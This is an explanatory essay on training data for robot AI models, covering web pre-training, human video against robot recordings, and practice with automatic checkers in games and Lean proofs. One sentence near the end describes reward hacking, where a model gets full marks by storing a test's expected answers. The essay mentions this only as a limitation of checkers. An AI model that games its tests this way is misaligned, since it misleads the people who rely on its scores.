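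Lin and colleagues tested this by adding a training stage between the VLM and the final robot model. In some runs this stage could change every parameter, and in others it used LoRA, which learns a small correction to the original parameters and so limits how far the model can move from its starting point. When the added stage taught Qwen3-VL to locate objects named in a sentence, LoRA raised success on Libero from 92.4% to 95.6%, while changing every parameter lowered it to 90.5%. When the added stage used robot recordings, both methods improved success on RoboCasa, from 49.5% to 54.0% with LoRA and to 52.0% when every parameter could change.

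Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Scaling*, protected their model in a different way. While training it on a broad collection of robot recordings, they froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers, and mixed in captioned images. They then unfroze everything for the final training on each task. Freezing those layers added 3.7 percentage points on a version of Libero with altered cameras, lighting and layouts.

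With the full method, a real robot arm put unfamiliar objects into a cup in 90% of attempts, compared with 65% for the same VLM without the intermediate stage. That gain comes partly from the additional robot recordings and other changes to the training, so it doesn't measure the effect of preservation alone.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the vision encoder must change. Both could be true if the encoder needs to adapt to the robot's final task, but training it heavily on other material first can do harm. Zhang and colleagues' extra round of training used the same collection of recordings as the final training, so the encoder was already adapting to relevant images.

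Mixing web data into the robot training is another way to preserve what a model learned earlier. This raised the largest RT-2's success rate in unfamiliar conditions from 52% to 63%, but the gain for the 5-billion-parameter version was only two percentage points.

### Taking the web data out of π0.5

π0.5 controls wheeled robots with two arms, and Black and colleagues tested it in homes that were not in its training data. The model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for that step. This makes it possible to see which half of the job the web data helps.

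The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage came from other sources, including other kinds of robots, and web images with captions, questions or marked objects. The researchers removed one source at a time:

- Without the web data, the robot did about as well at putting away dishes and laundry, filling a drawer and making a bed. With ten attempts per task, the test could have missed a small difference.
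- Without the web data, it did significantly worse when an instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot data. It also got worse at choosing the next step.
- Without the recordings from other kinds of robots, it did significantly worse on both the household tasks and the instructions about objects.

The model without web data still began as a VLM, so the experiment measures only the value of continuing to train on web data. The value of web pre-training as a whole could be much larger.

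Black and colleagues also let GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, choose the steps while π0.5 carried them out. GPT-4 had learned from far more web text than π0.5, but this combination did worst of all those tested, even worse than versions of π0.5 that never wrote out a step. The full π0.5, which chose its own steps, did slightly better than π0.5 did when a human expert chose them. Even deciding what to do next depends partly on experience with the robot. But GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might choose better.

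### A new robot and an air fryer

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. The model has a VLM with 4 billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). The training signal from the action expert can't change the VLM, which is another way to protect what the VLM learned earlier.

π0.7 can also receive a picture of what the robot's cameras should see when it finishes the current step. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture can. A separate model draws these pictures. It began as an image generator trained on web data, and the researchers trained it further on robot recordings and videos.

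In one test, Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The company had recorded folding only on other robots, including a much smaller one, and the larger arms required different movements. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the model's success rate matched that of expert operators who had an average of 375 hours of experience steering robots but were trying to fold with these arms for the first time.

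In another test, the researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. It made a few false starts and completed part of the task. When a person talked it through each step, it did much better. The researchers then used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses steps, without anyone having to steer the robot's arms. After that, the robot could do the task without a coach.

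The company searched its training data for anything similar and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some data from a public collection made with a different robot arm. It thinks the model's knowledge of air fryers probably came from both robot recordings and the web.

### Knowing what to do and controlling the movement

These results suggest a distinction between **semantic transfer**, which helps a robot choose the right object or next step, and **motor transfer**, which helps it make the movement. Web data seems to provide a good deal of semantic transfer but little motor transfer. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, is divided in a similar way, with one model that plans the steps in words and another that turns them into movements.

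On SimplerEnv, for example, all six Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison picked up an eggplant in at least 79% of attempts, but none of them, large or small, ever stacked one cube on another. Kosmos-2, which is much worse at answering general questions, stacked the cubes 29% of the time.

Libero has a limited range of scenes and tasks, so a robot there needs little general knowledge, yet models trained from scratch did much worse than web-trained ones. Web training must have helped with something besides the meaning of words. Most likely it helped the models see where objects are, which a robot needs both to choose an object and to reach it. Web training can also help guide movement. π0.7 uses pictures from a web-trained image generator, which can show how the gripper should hold a handle. The action expert still has to make the movement, but the picture gives it a more precise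 target.

Folding the T-shirts was a case of motor transfer, since the new arms had to move differently. But the skill came from other robots, not from the web. This supports the idea that robots need recordings of movement, though the recordings don't all have to come from the same robot.

The air fryer fits the distinction least well. The robot could already make most of the movements but lacked the right order of steps. Web pages are full of instructions for using kitchen appliances, yet the model still needed coaching. Written instructions for such tasks, like those for tying a shoelace, leave out steps that people take without thinking, such as moving an arm back before pulling the basket out.

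If the distinction is roughly right, web data can spare developers from recording every object in every kitchen, but not from recording each new kind of movement. Web data also provides only limited help with unfamiliar scenes. On the August 2026 leaderboard for RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark that Xiaomi also used, π0.5 succeeded in 15% of attempts at the standard generalisation tests and 1% at the randomised version. The model from *Beyond Data Scaling* fell from 12% to 1%. The best of the 35 entries, DM0.5, succeeded in 19% of attempts across the whole benchmark.

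## Can video of people replace recordings of robots?

Web text and pictures help a robot choose the right object but teach it little about how to move. Video of people doing tasks shows movement and can be recorded without a robot. Most of the research uses egocentric video, filmed with a camera on the person's head, because the view resembles that of a camera above a robot's arms.

Unlike a teleoperation recording, a video contains only pictures, so a developer has to work out the movements or find a way to train without them.

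### Turning video into training data

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by the chipmaker Nvidia, worked out the movements by tracking hands:

1. One program estimates how the camera moved, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand.
2. Another program locates 21 points on each hand in every frame.
3. The researchers record how the wrist moved from its starting position, and convert the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints.

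Each example then has the same form as a robot recording. For robots with simple grippers, *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between the person's thumb and index finger as a substitute for how far the gripper is open.

Video of people never exactly matches recordings of robots, because people and robots look different and move differently. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) calls this a domain gap. A person can hold a bottle with three fingers and turn the cap with the other two, which a two-fingered gripper can't copy. Some earlier researchers masked the person out of the picture or used a generative model to replace human hands with robot hands.

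Another method trains a model to predict the next frames of a video, which doesn't require hand positions. *mimic-video* (2025) argues that this teaches a model how objects move, bend and respond to force, which captioned still pictures can't. A world-action model (WAM) combines the two methods by predicting both future video and the movements.

*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, describes a way to use footage in which hand tracking fails. One network compresses the change between two successive frames into a short code, called a latent action, and another network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code for a cup sliding left can be nearly the same whether a hand or a gripper moved the cup.

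Ma and colleagues tested how much the tracked hand movements help. They trained WAMs on the same 1,000 hours of video, with and without hand movements, then trained each model on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, using 50 demonstrations per task. In scenes with new backgrounds, the model trained on video alone succeeded 13% of the time, and longer pre-training hardly helped. A model given hand movements for only half of the video succeeded 35% of the time after the same amount of training. In familiar scenes, the model trained on video alone succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a model trained without any human video.

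Most of the benefit therefore came from the tracked movements. But the models had started as a general video generator, so they may have had little left to learn from predicting more video.

Predicting video is still useful when the robot acts. One of their models could choose movements directly or generate the future video first. Generating the video first raised its success rate from 73% to 82% in familiar scenes and from 48% to 57% with new backgrounds. But generating video at every step requires more computation, as *mimic-video* points out.

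### Twenty thousand hours of hands

Zheng and colleagues pre-trained a vision-language-action model on up to 20,854 hours of first-person video of people, then fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations of five dexterous tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating and sorting playing cards, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000.

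The model's error in predicting hand movements in held-out human video followed the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where D is the amount of human video. Zheng and colleagues give D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the video then lowers the error by about 0.002, and the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested. The formula fits almost perfectly, but it can't hold indefinitely, since it predicts an error of zero at about 3 million hours.

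Finger movements were an important part of the data. When the researchers pre-trained on wrist movements alone, the robot often held the tongs too weakly or closed its hand too early.

### Human hours against robot hours

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested in *HumanScale* whether the same number of hours of robot recordings would have been better. They pre-trained one WAM on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot. They then fine-tuned both on 100 robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks and measured the error in predicted robot movements on those tasks and 25 others. The figures for the model without this pre-training come from the percentages they report.

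| Pre-training | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General video generator only | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 |
| Plus 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| Plus 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Human video and more robot data were about equally useful on the 15 tasks. On new tasks, the error was 20% lower with human video, while more robot data hardly helped.

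The comparison used equal hours of human video and robot data, but 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 clips, while 100 hours of robot data contained about 8,000, because robot arms move slowly and spend more time idle. The researchers had also selected the human video for its variety. The comparison is fair for a developer who pays by the hour, but it doesn't show that a robot would learn more from human movements than from equally varied robot movements.

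*HumanScale* also reports tests on a real robot, but these compared results only with and without pre-training on human video. With it, the robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. Without it, the rates were 40% and 0%. The paper's abstract misleadingly presents these gains as part of the comparison with robot data.

Much the same team later compared success rates in the simulator. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that in unfamiliar scenes, robot data was slightly better with 100 hours of each, but human video was better from 500 hours upwards. With new backgrounds, 1,000 hours of human video gave a 48.2% success rate, compared with 45.6% for 5,000 hours of robot data.

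Human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. With new backgrounds, a model pre-trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five demonstrations per task than a model without that pre-training did after 50. The reduction was smaller in familiar scenes. With ten demonstrations per task, pre-training raised the success rate from 34.5% to 50.1%.

For a stronger version of the model, the team increased the human video to 50,000 hours:

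| Human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with clutter, lighting and table height also changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In familiar scenes, the robot's success rate stayed between 87% and 89% whatever the amount of human video. With new backgrounds, 50,000 hours of video raised the rate by 44 percentage points, and the first 100 hours accounted for 20 of those points. Human video therefore mainly helped the robot cope with surroundings that its own demonstrations didn't cover.

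### Which movements transfer?

*EgoStudy* examined how human video affects different parts of a movement. The study used about 1,850 hours of human video, filtered from some 18,000, along with 273 hours of recordings from a real two-armed robot with multi-fingered hands and 81 hours from a simulated one. The researchers trained a VLA and a WAM on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the human video.

Human video made up 75% of every model's training examples, and the robot examples were the same for every model. A model given 1% of the video saw the same 18 hours repeatedly, so the experiment measures the value of more varied human video, not of more training.

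| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Success on simulated tasks | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

These are modest gains for a hundredfold increase in video. The errors are squared, so a 20% fall means the typical distance from the correct position fell by only about 11%. The researchers measured success in 240 attempts per model, after further training on simulated robot data. The increases amount to 13 and 14 more successes, and either could be due to chance.

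The errors in wrist rotation and finger position didn't fall consistently. The researchers suggest that mistakes in hand tracking hide small movements more than large ones. During contact, a small error can also change which part of a finger touches an object. A robot hand may also need to adjust differently from a human hand to keep its grip.

*EgoScale*'s results on tongs and syringes seem to conflict with this. That study had over ten times as much video, and its models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours started to overfit. It also measured success on whole tasks after training on robot demonstrations, so better arm movements and better perception of the scene may explain part of the improvement. Neither study shows that video can teach a robot how hard to grip, which Brooks considers essential for skilled handwork.

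The type of video mattered a great deal. In *EgoStudy*, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high with video from one collection of tabletop tasks as with a similar amount of video from several collections. Detailed captions and cutting the video into complete actions also helped.

The WAM made smaller errors and succeeded slightly more often than the VLA, but the VLA's error fell more as the amount of human video grew. When the WAM started from a less capable video generator, with 5 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, it gained little from more human video. VLAs with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters gained about equally. The researchers suggest that a WAM uses some of its capacity to predict what a human or robot hand looks like, which a VLA can ignore.

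### Does robot data have to come first?

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that human video did not help a model until it had learned from a wide range of robot data (*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*). They fine-tuned π0.5 on robot data mixed with 14 hours of human recordings, which showed something in each task that the robot data lacked.

| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only | With human video |
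|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg figures are the share of eggs the robot sorted correctly. Without human video, it placed them in the two cartons more or less at random. The researchers compared human recordings with new recordings from the robot itself on three tasks. Human recordings were nearly as useful for two of them, but the robot's own recordings were clearly better for clearing a table.

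The researchers repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on less varied robot data. Adding human video didn't help models pre-trained on no robot data or on a quarter of the full variety, but it produced clear gains at three quarters or more. Adding data from other kinds of robots increased those gains further. In the models with little robot pre-training, the representations of human and robot images were completely separate. They overlapped more as the robot data became more varied.

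By contrast, *EgoScale* and *HumanScale* started with human video and added robot data later, with good results. One reason for the difference is the amount of data. The fourteen hours in Kareer and colleagues' experiment are probably too little to learn how a hand's movements correspond to a gripper's, so their model had to be able to relate different bodies already.

The tests also differed. Zheng and colleagues' main test measured how well a model learned a task from robot demonstrations of that task. Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something that only people had demonstrated, which is harder.

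In a test closer to replacing robot recordings with video of people, Zheng and colleagues gave the robot a single demonstration of a new task, along with 100 human demonstrations for each object. They had first pre-trained the model on 20,000 hours of human video, then trained it on 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings, in which people and robots did 344 similar tasks in front of matching cameras. With both stages, the robot folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. Models that skipped either stage failed.

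Robot data therefore doesn't have to come first, but a model seems to need some data that connects human and robot bodies before it can learn a new task mainly from people. Similarly, small language models translated badly without the text that connected two languages, which was a fraction of a percent of their training text. The matched recordings in *EgoScale* amount to about 0.3% of the human video.

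Human video can also help when a model has plenty of robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* describes a test in which a real robot attempted 20 tasks without any demonstrations of them, guided by a picture of the desired result. A model trained on 14,618 hours of robot data succeeded in 20.0% of attempts. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised the success rate to 30.5%.

With only ten attempts per task, individual results varied widely. Success at shaking a bottle rose from 60% to 90%, but success at lifting a block fell from 80% to 30%. The robot never opened a hardcover book or plugged in a cable with either model. Increasing the robot data in each training batch from about a quarter to half raised success on the ten hard tasks from 19% to 27%, but lowered it on the ten easy ones from 42% to 31%.

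### A million hours

Dyna Robotics (2026) pre-trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of egocentric video and no robot data. The company then fine-tuned versions of the model on robot recordings. According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the overall score on 14 tasks rose as follows:

| Human video | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% |
| 10,000 hours | 28% |
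| 100,000 hours | 45% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 53% |

These results come from the company itself, and they show that the robot was still far from reliable with a thousand times more video. Its success rate for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours of video and reached 90% at a million. If this is one of the 14 tasks and the score is a simple average, it accounts for more than six of the eight percentage points gained in that last step, and the other tasks barely improved on average.

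Dyna Robotics also reports that 13 minutes of data were enough for a pair of five-fingered robot hands to twist open a bottle cap. At one customer's site, DYNA-2 passed 87% of the time, compared with 46% for the previous model. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human video, because the previous model was a VLA and DYNA-2 is a WAM.

### Free video and paid video

People had already produced web text for other reasons, and only some human video is like that. Kareer and colleagues had people repeat each task and keep their hands in view, and distinguish these recordings from the kind of video on YouTube. The *EgoStudy* team recorded nearly half of the study's human video, and most of the rest came from research collections. One of the largest public collections, Egocentric-100K, contains 100,405 hours filmed by 14,228 factory workers wearing cameras. Dyna Robotics' announcement doesn't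 give the source of the company's million hours.

The best evidence for free video comes from *HumanScale*, which used 5,000 hours from HumanNet, a collection of web video. *Open-HumanWAM* also took about 40,700 of its 50,000 hours from the internet, but its comparison between human and robot data used footage from head-mounted cameras with tracked hands, not web video.

HumanNet has over 800,000 hours of first-person video, or about 90 years. That is more than any robot dataset but far below Goldberg's 100,000 years. The web has much more video filmed from other angles, but a program can't track hands that are hidden or out of frame.

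The start-up Rhoda AI is trying to use general web video. Its paper *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) describes a model that controls a robot by generating video. According to The Robot Report, the company pre-trains the model on hundreds of millions of videos, then uses smaller amounts of robot data to teach it to turn the predicted video into movements. The model can learn a new task from as little as 20 hours of recordings, according to the podcast RoboPapers.

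Generalist's GEN-1, which was trained on data from wearable devices instead of web video, needed only about one hour, though the tasks were different. The 20-hour figure also doesn't show how much the web video helped, because that would require running the same test on a model trained without it. *HumanScale* gives some reason to doubt that it helped much, since its baseline, a general video generator fine-tuned on the same robot demonstrations, never succeeded with new objects. But Rhoda's model may get more out of web video because it generates video to control the robot.

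Even if free video is not enough, paid video is cheap compared with teleoperation. At the 21 to 26 yuan an hour that data collectors earn in China, a million hours would cost about $3 million to $4 million in wages. If only a tenth of the footage were usable, as in *EgoStudy*, a million usable hours would cost $30 million to $40 million. A million hours of teleoperation at $100 an hour would cost $100 million.

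## Can practice with automatic feedback replace human data?

People still have to film video, however cheap it becomes. A machine that learned by practising could make its own data if there were a way to check which attempts had worked.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A common version for language models has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer an advantage:

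advantage = score of the answer − average score of all the answers

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers eight times, and the program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are right, each has an advantage of +0.75, and the six wrong ones each have −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

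A model that starts with no skill often can't learn from practice because it almost never succeeds. If a task has 20 steps, each with ten options of which only one is right, a model choosing at random succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. A model that already chooses correctly 80% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

Understanding AI describes a 2017 robotics experiment that ran into this problem. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail. When they rewarded only complete success, the hand didn't learn. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

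### Games without human examples

Board games show how far practice can go with no human examples at all. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, initially learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, started with random parameters and the rules of each game. It learned as follows:

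1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p. It also predicts the result of the game, v.
2. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks moves for both players this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
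4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters.

The first term in step 4 trains the network to predict who will win, and the second trains it to choose the moves that the search ranked highest. The next search is better because it uses the improved network.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips.

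A beginner who never wins has no successes to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always equally weak. Even two chess players who move at random sometimes reach checkmate, so some games have a winner from the start. The rules are also a perfect simulator because they determine exactly what each move does. AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn a complex task without human data, but few tasks outside games come with an exact simulator and an undisputed result.

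### Practising proofs

Mathematics has no opponent to practice against, but a computer can check proofs automatically. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or program proves a statement by applying small commands called tactics. For example, to prove that there is a prime number larger than n, one tactic might introduce the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and it accepts the finished proof only if every step is valid.

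People have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary mathematical language. Formal mathematics is therefore a good test of whether practice can make up for scarce data. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a network with 3 billion parameters. They trained it in stages:

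| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Steps from human-written Lean proofs | About 300,000 |
| Preparing problems | Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million, turned into 80 million Lean problems |
| Practice | Attempts checked by Lean | About 80,000 chip-days |

The third stage was necessary because proofs, unlike chess games, don't all begin from the same position. A language model translated each problem into Lean, usually in many versions. A faulty translation could still be useful, because it was a valid statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. During practice, AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, which encouraged short proofs.

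For a very hard problem, another program wrote many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on those first. On past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 33.2% with two chip-minutes of search per problem and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of practice on variants. It solved over 70% in algebra and number theory but only about 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

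AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each solution then took two to three days.

AlphaProof needed few human proofs in Lean, but it still relied on a lot of human writing. It was pre-trained on about a million tokens of code and mathematics for every Lean proof step it learned to imitate. People had also written the million problems. Hubert and colleagues call pre-training an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller formal datasets. Practice replaced most of the Lean proofs people would otherwise have had to write, but unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof did not start from nothing.

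### Research mathematics

By late 2026, AI systems had gone from solving competition problems to solving famous open ones. In October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment focusing is much weaker. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI obtained the AI-generated proof for all dimensions on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

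In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Volunteers confirmed it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two tools to check that the code proved the right statement, and several independent programs to check the proof itself.

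These results count less heavily against the data explanation than they first seem to. A model can't have had human examples of these proofs to copy, and formal proofs of any kind used to be rare. But OpenAI's model wrote its proof of local smoothing in ordinary mathematical language before anyone had a Lean version, and the web has a great deal of mathematics in that language, including textbooks, research papers and discussions of failed approaches.

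Machines also ended the shortage of formal proofs by translating informal ones. In September, Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company could do the same in 30 hours by November. A few months earlier, Meta's similar translation of 26 textbooks had been full of errors. Lean resembled a low-resource language in that plentiful text in another language helped models learn to write it.

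Training on a wide range of text may also help models find ideas. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone in AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says an AI result in geometry about distances between points showed that number theory had more to offer such questions than mathematicians had suspected. A model trained on the literature of both fields has an advantage in making that kind of connection.

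These successes still depend on choosing among many attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an OpenAI release from early October with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. Of these results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the model's success came from practice, reading or the number of attempts.

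### Does practice teach anything new?

Experiments on smaller models make it easier to separate the effect of practice from that of earlier training on text. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a language model, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers without giving it worked solutions during that stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But the model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before this practice began.

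Also in 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues had a small Qwen model, already pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, practice by answering a single problem over and over. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as it did with 1,200 practice problems. All but 8.6 percentage points of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. One problem can't teach all the mathematics on the test, so the model must have already known most of what it needed.

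*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, trained a model without any human-written problems. The model invented small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and then tried to solve them. Running the program showed whether an answer was right. To keep the puzzles useful, the researchers rewarded the model for inventing puzzles it could solve only some of the time. This practice raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests by 15.2 percentage points, although none of the puzzles came from those tests. This model, too, had already been trained on trillions of tokens.

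In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on MATH500 still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. The researchers think the training strengthened a habit the model already had of working through problems in code. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. Much of the early evidence on practice came from Qwen models, so other models may need more feedback than that evidence suggests.

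The main dispute is about whether practice adds abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem that it solves 2% of the time is almost certain to be solved in 256 attempts. Models that had practised did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that practice mostly helped models find solutions that were already within their reach, while making them explore less.

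Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that earlier experiments had given models too little practice. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weak and small where it was already strong.

Both results are possible if practice builds on what a model can partly do. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue tested this with small models that they trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Practice produced new abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when they were far too hard. It also carried a skill over to a new kind of story when such stories made up about 1% of the pre-training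 text, but not when there were almost none.

One test also suggests that provers draw on their training data. Li, at Oxford, renamed the terms in a Lean game about whole numbers, so that models had to work from the definitions rather than familiar names. Every model took longer, though the logic was the same.

Whether raising success from 2% to 90% counts as a new ability rarely matters in practice, but it matters for forecasting because a model in a field with no pre-training data may have no initial successes to build on. The evidence from mathematics shows that a field can manage with few examples of the exact task if it has a reliable checker and plenty of related text. It doesn't show that the checker alone would have been enough.

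### Which tasks can a program check?

A checker converts computing power into training examples, so a fast one can make a shortage of human examples much less serious. In a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. Many problems are much harder to solve than to check, such as a sudoku. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

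- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A program can check many solutions at the same time.
- The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

Andrej Karpathy, who previously worked at OpenAI and Tesla, makes a similar case in *Verifiability* (2025). Karpathy argues that conventional software automates tasks people can specify, while AI now automates tasks they can verify. To learn a task through this kind of practice, a model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. On other tasks, it has to improve by imitating people or through skills that happen to carry over. Karpathy uses this to explain why models can be excellent at mathematics and code but clumsy at tasks that look easier.

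In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will largely determine how soon AI changes society. Epoch AI's tests on its own work fit their description of the gap.

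Checkability can't fully explain the order in which fields were automated. Translation was automated early without a reliable automatic checker, and computer use came later than coding even though it is about as easy to score. The best case for checkability is that it affects how far a model improves after it has learned what it can from human data.

A checker also has to measure the right thing. If a program's score depends on ten tests, a model can get full marks by storing the ten expected answers. Lean is much harder to exploit, but a valid proof is useless to a mathematician if the statement was badly translated into Lean, so the volunteers separately checked the wording of the Riemann hypothesis.

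### Why robots practise in simulation

Real robots do badly on Karpathy's second condition because they can't make many attempts quickly. Around 2016, Google ran what Construction Physics calls an "arm farm", a group of robot arms that practised picking up objects while a program recorded whether they had succeeded. Using up to 14 arms, Google collected about 800,000 attempts in two months, whereas AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about ten minutes.

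Resetting a robot's task after each attempt is also difficult. A chess program can set up a new board instantly, but after a robot breaks an egg, somebody has to clean the table and fetch another egg. Most developers therefore use simulation for reinforcement learning, particularly to teach robots to walk.

The robotics company Figure built a virtual copy of its humanoid robot and let it try to walk millions of times. The simulation produced years of experience in hours, and the resulting model also worked on the real robot. Understanding AI also describes a model from Skild that trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years and could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

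Walking suits this kind of practice because the manufacturer knows the robot's weight and shape, and most of the contact is between its feet and the ground. An untrained robot also gets useful feedback early, because staying upright for two seconds can score higher than staying upright for one. A robot hand learning to use a hammer may get no useful feedback at first, because it may never touch the hammer by moving at random.

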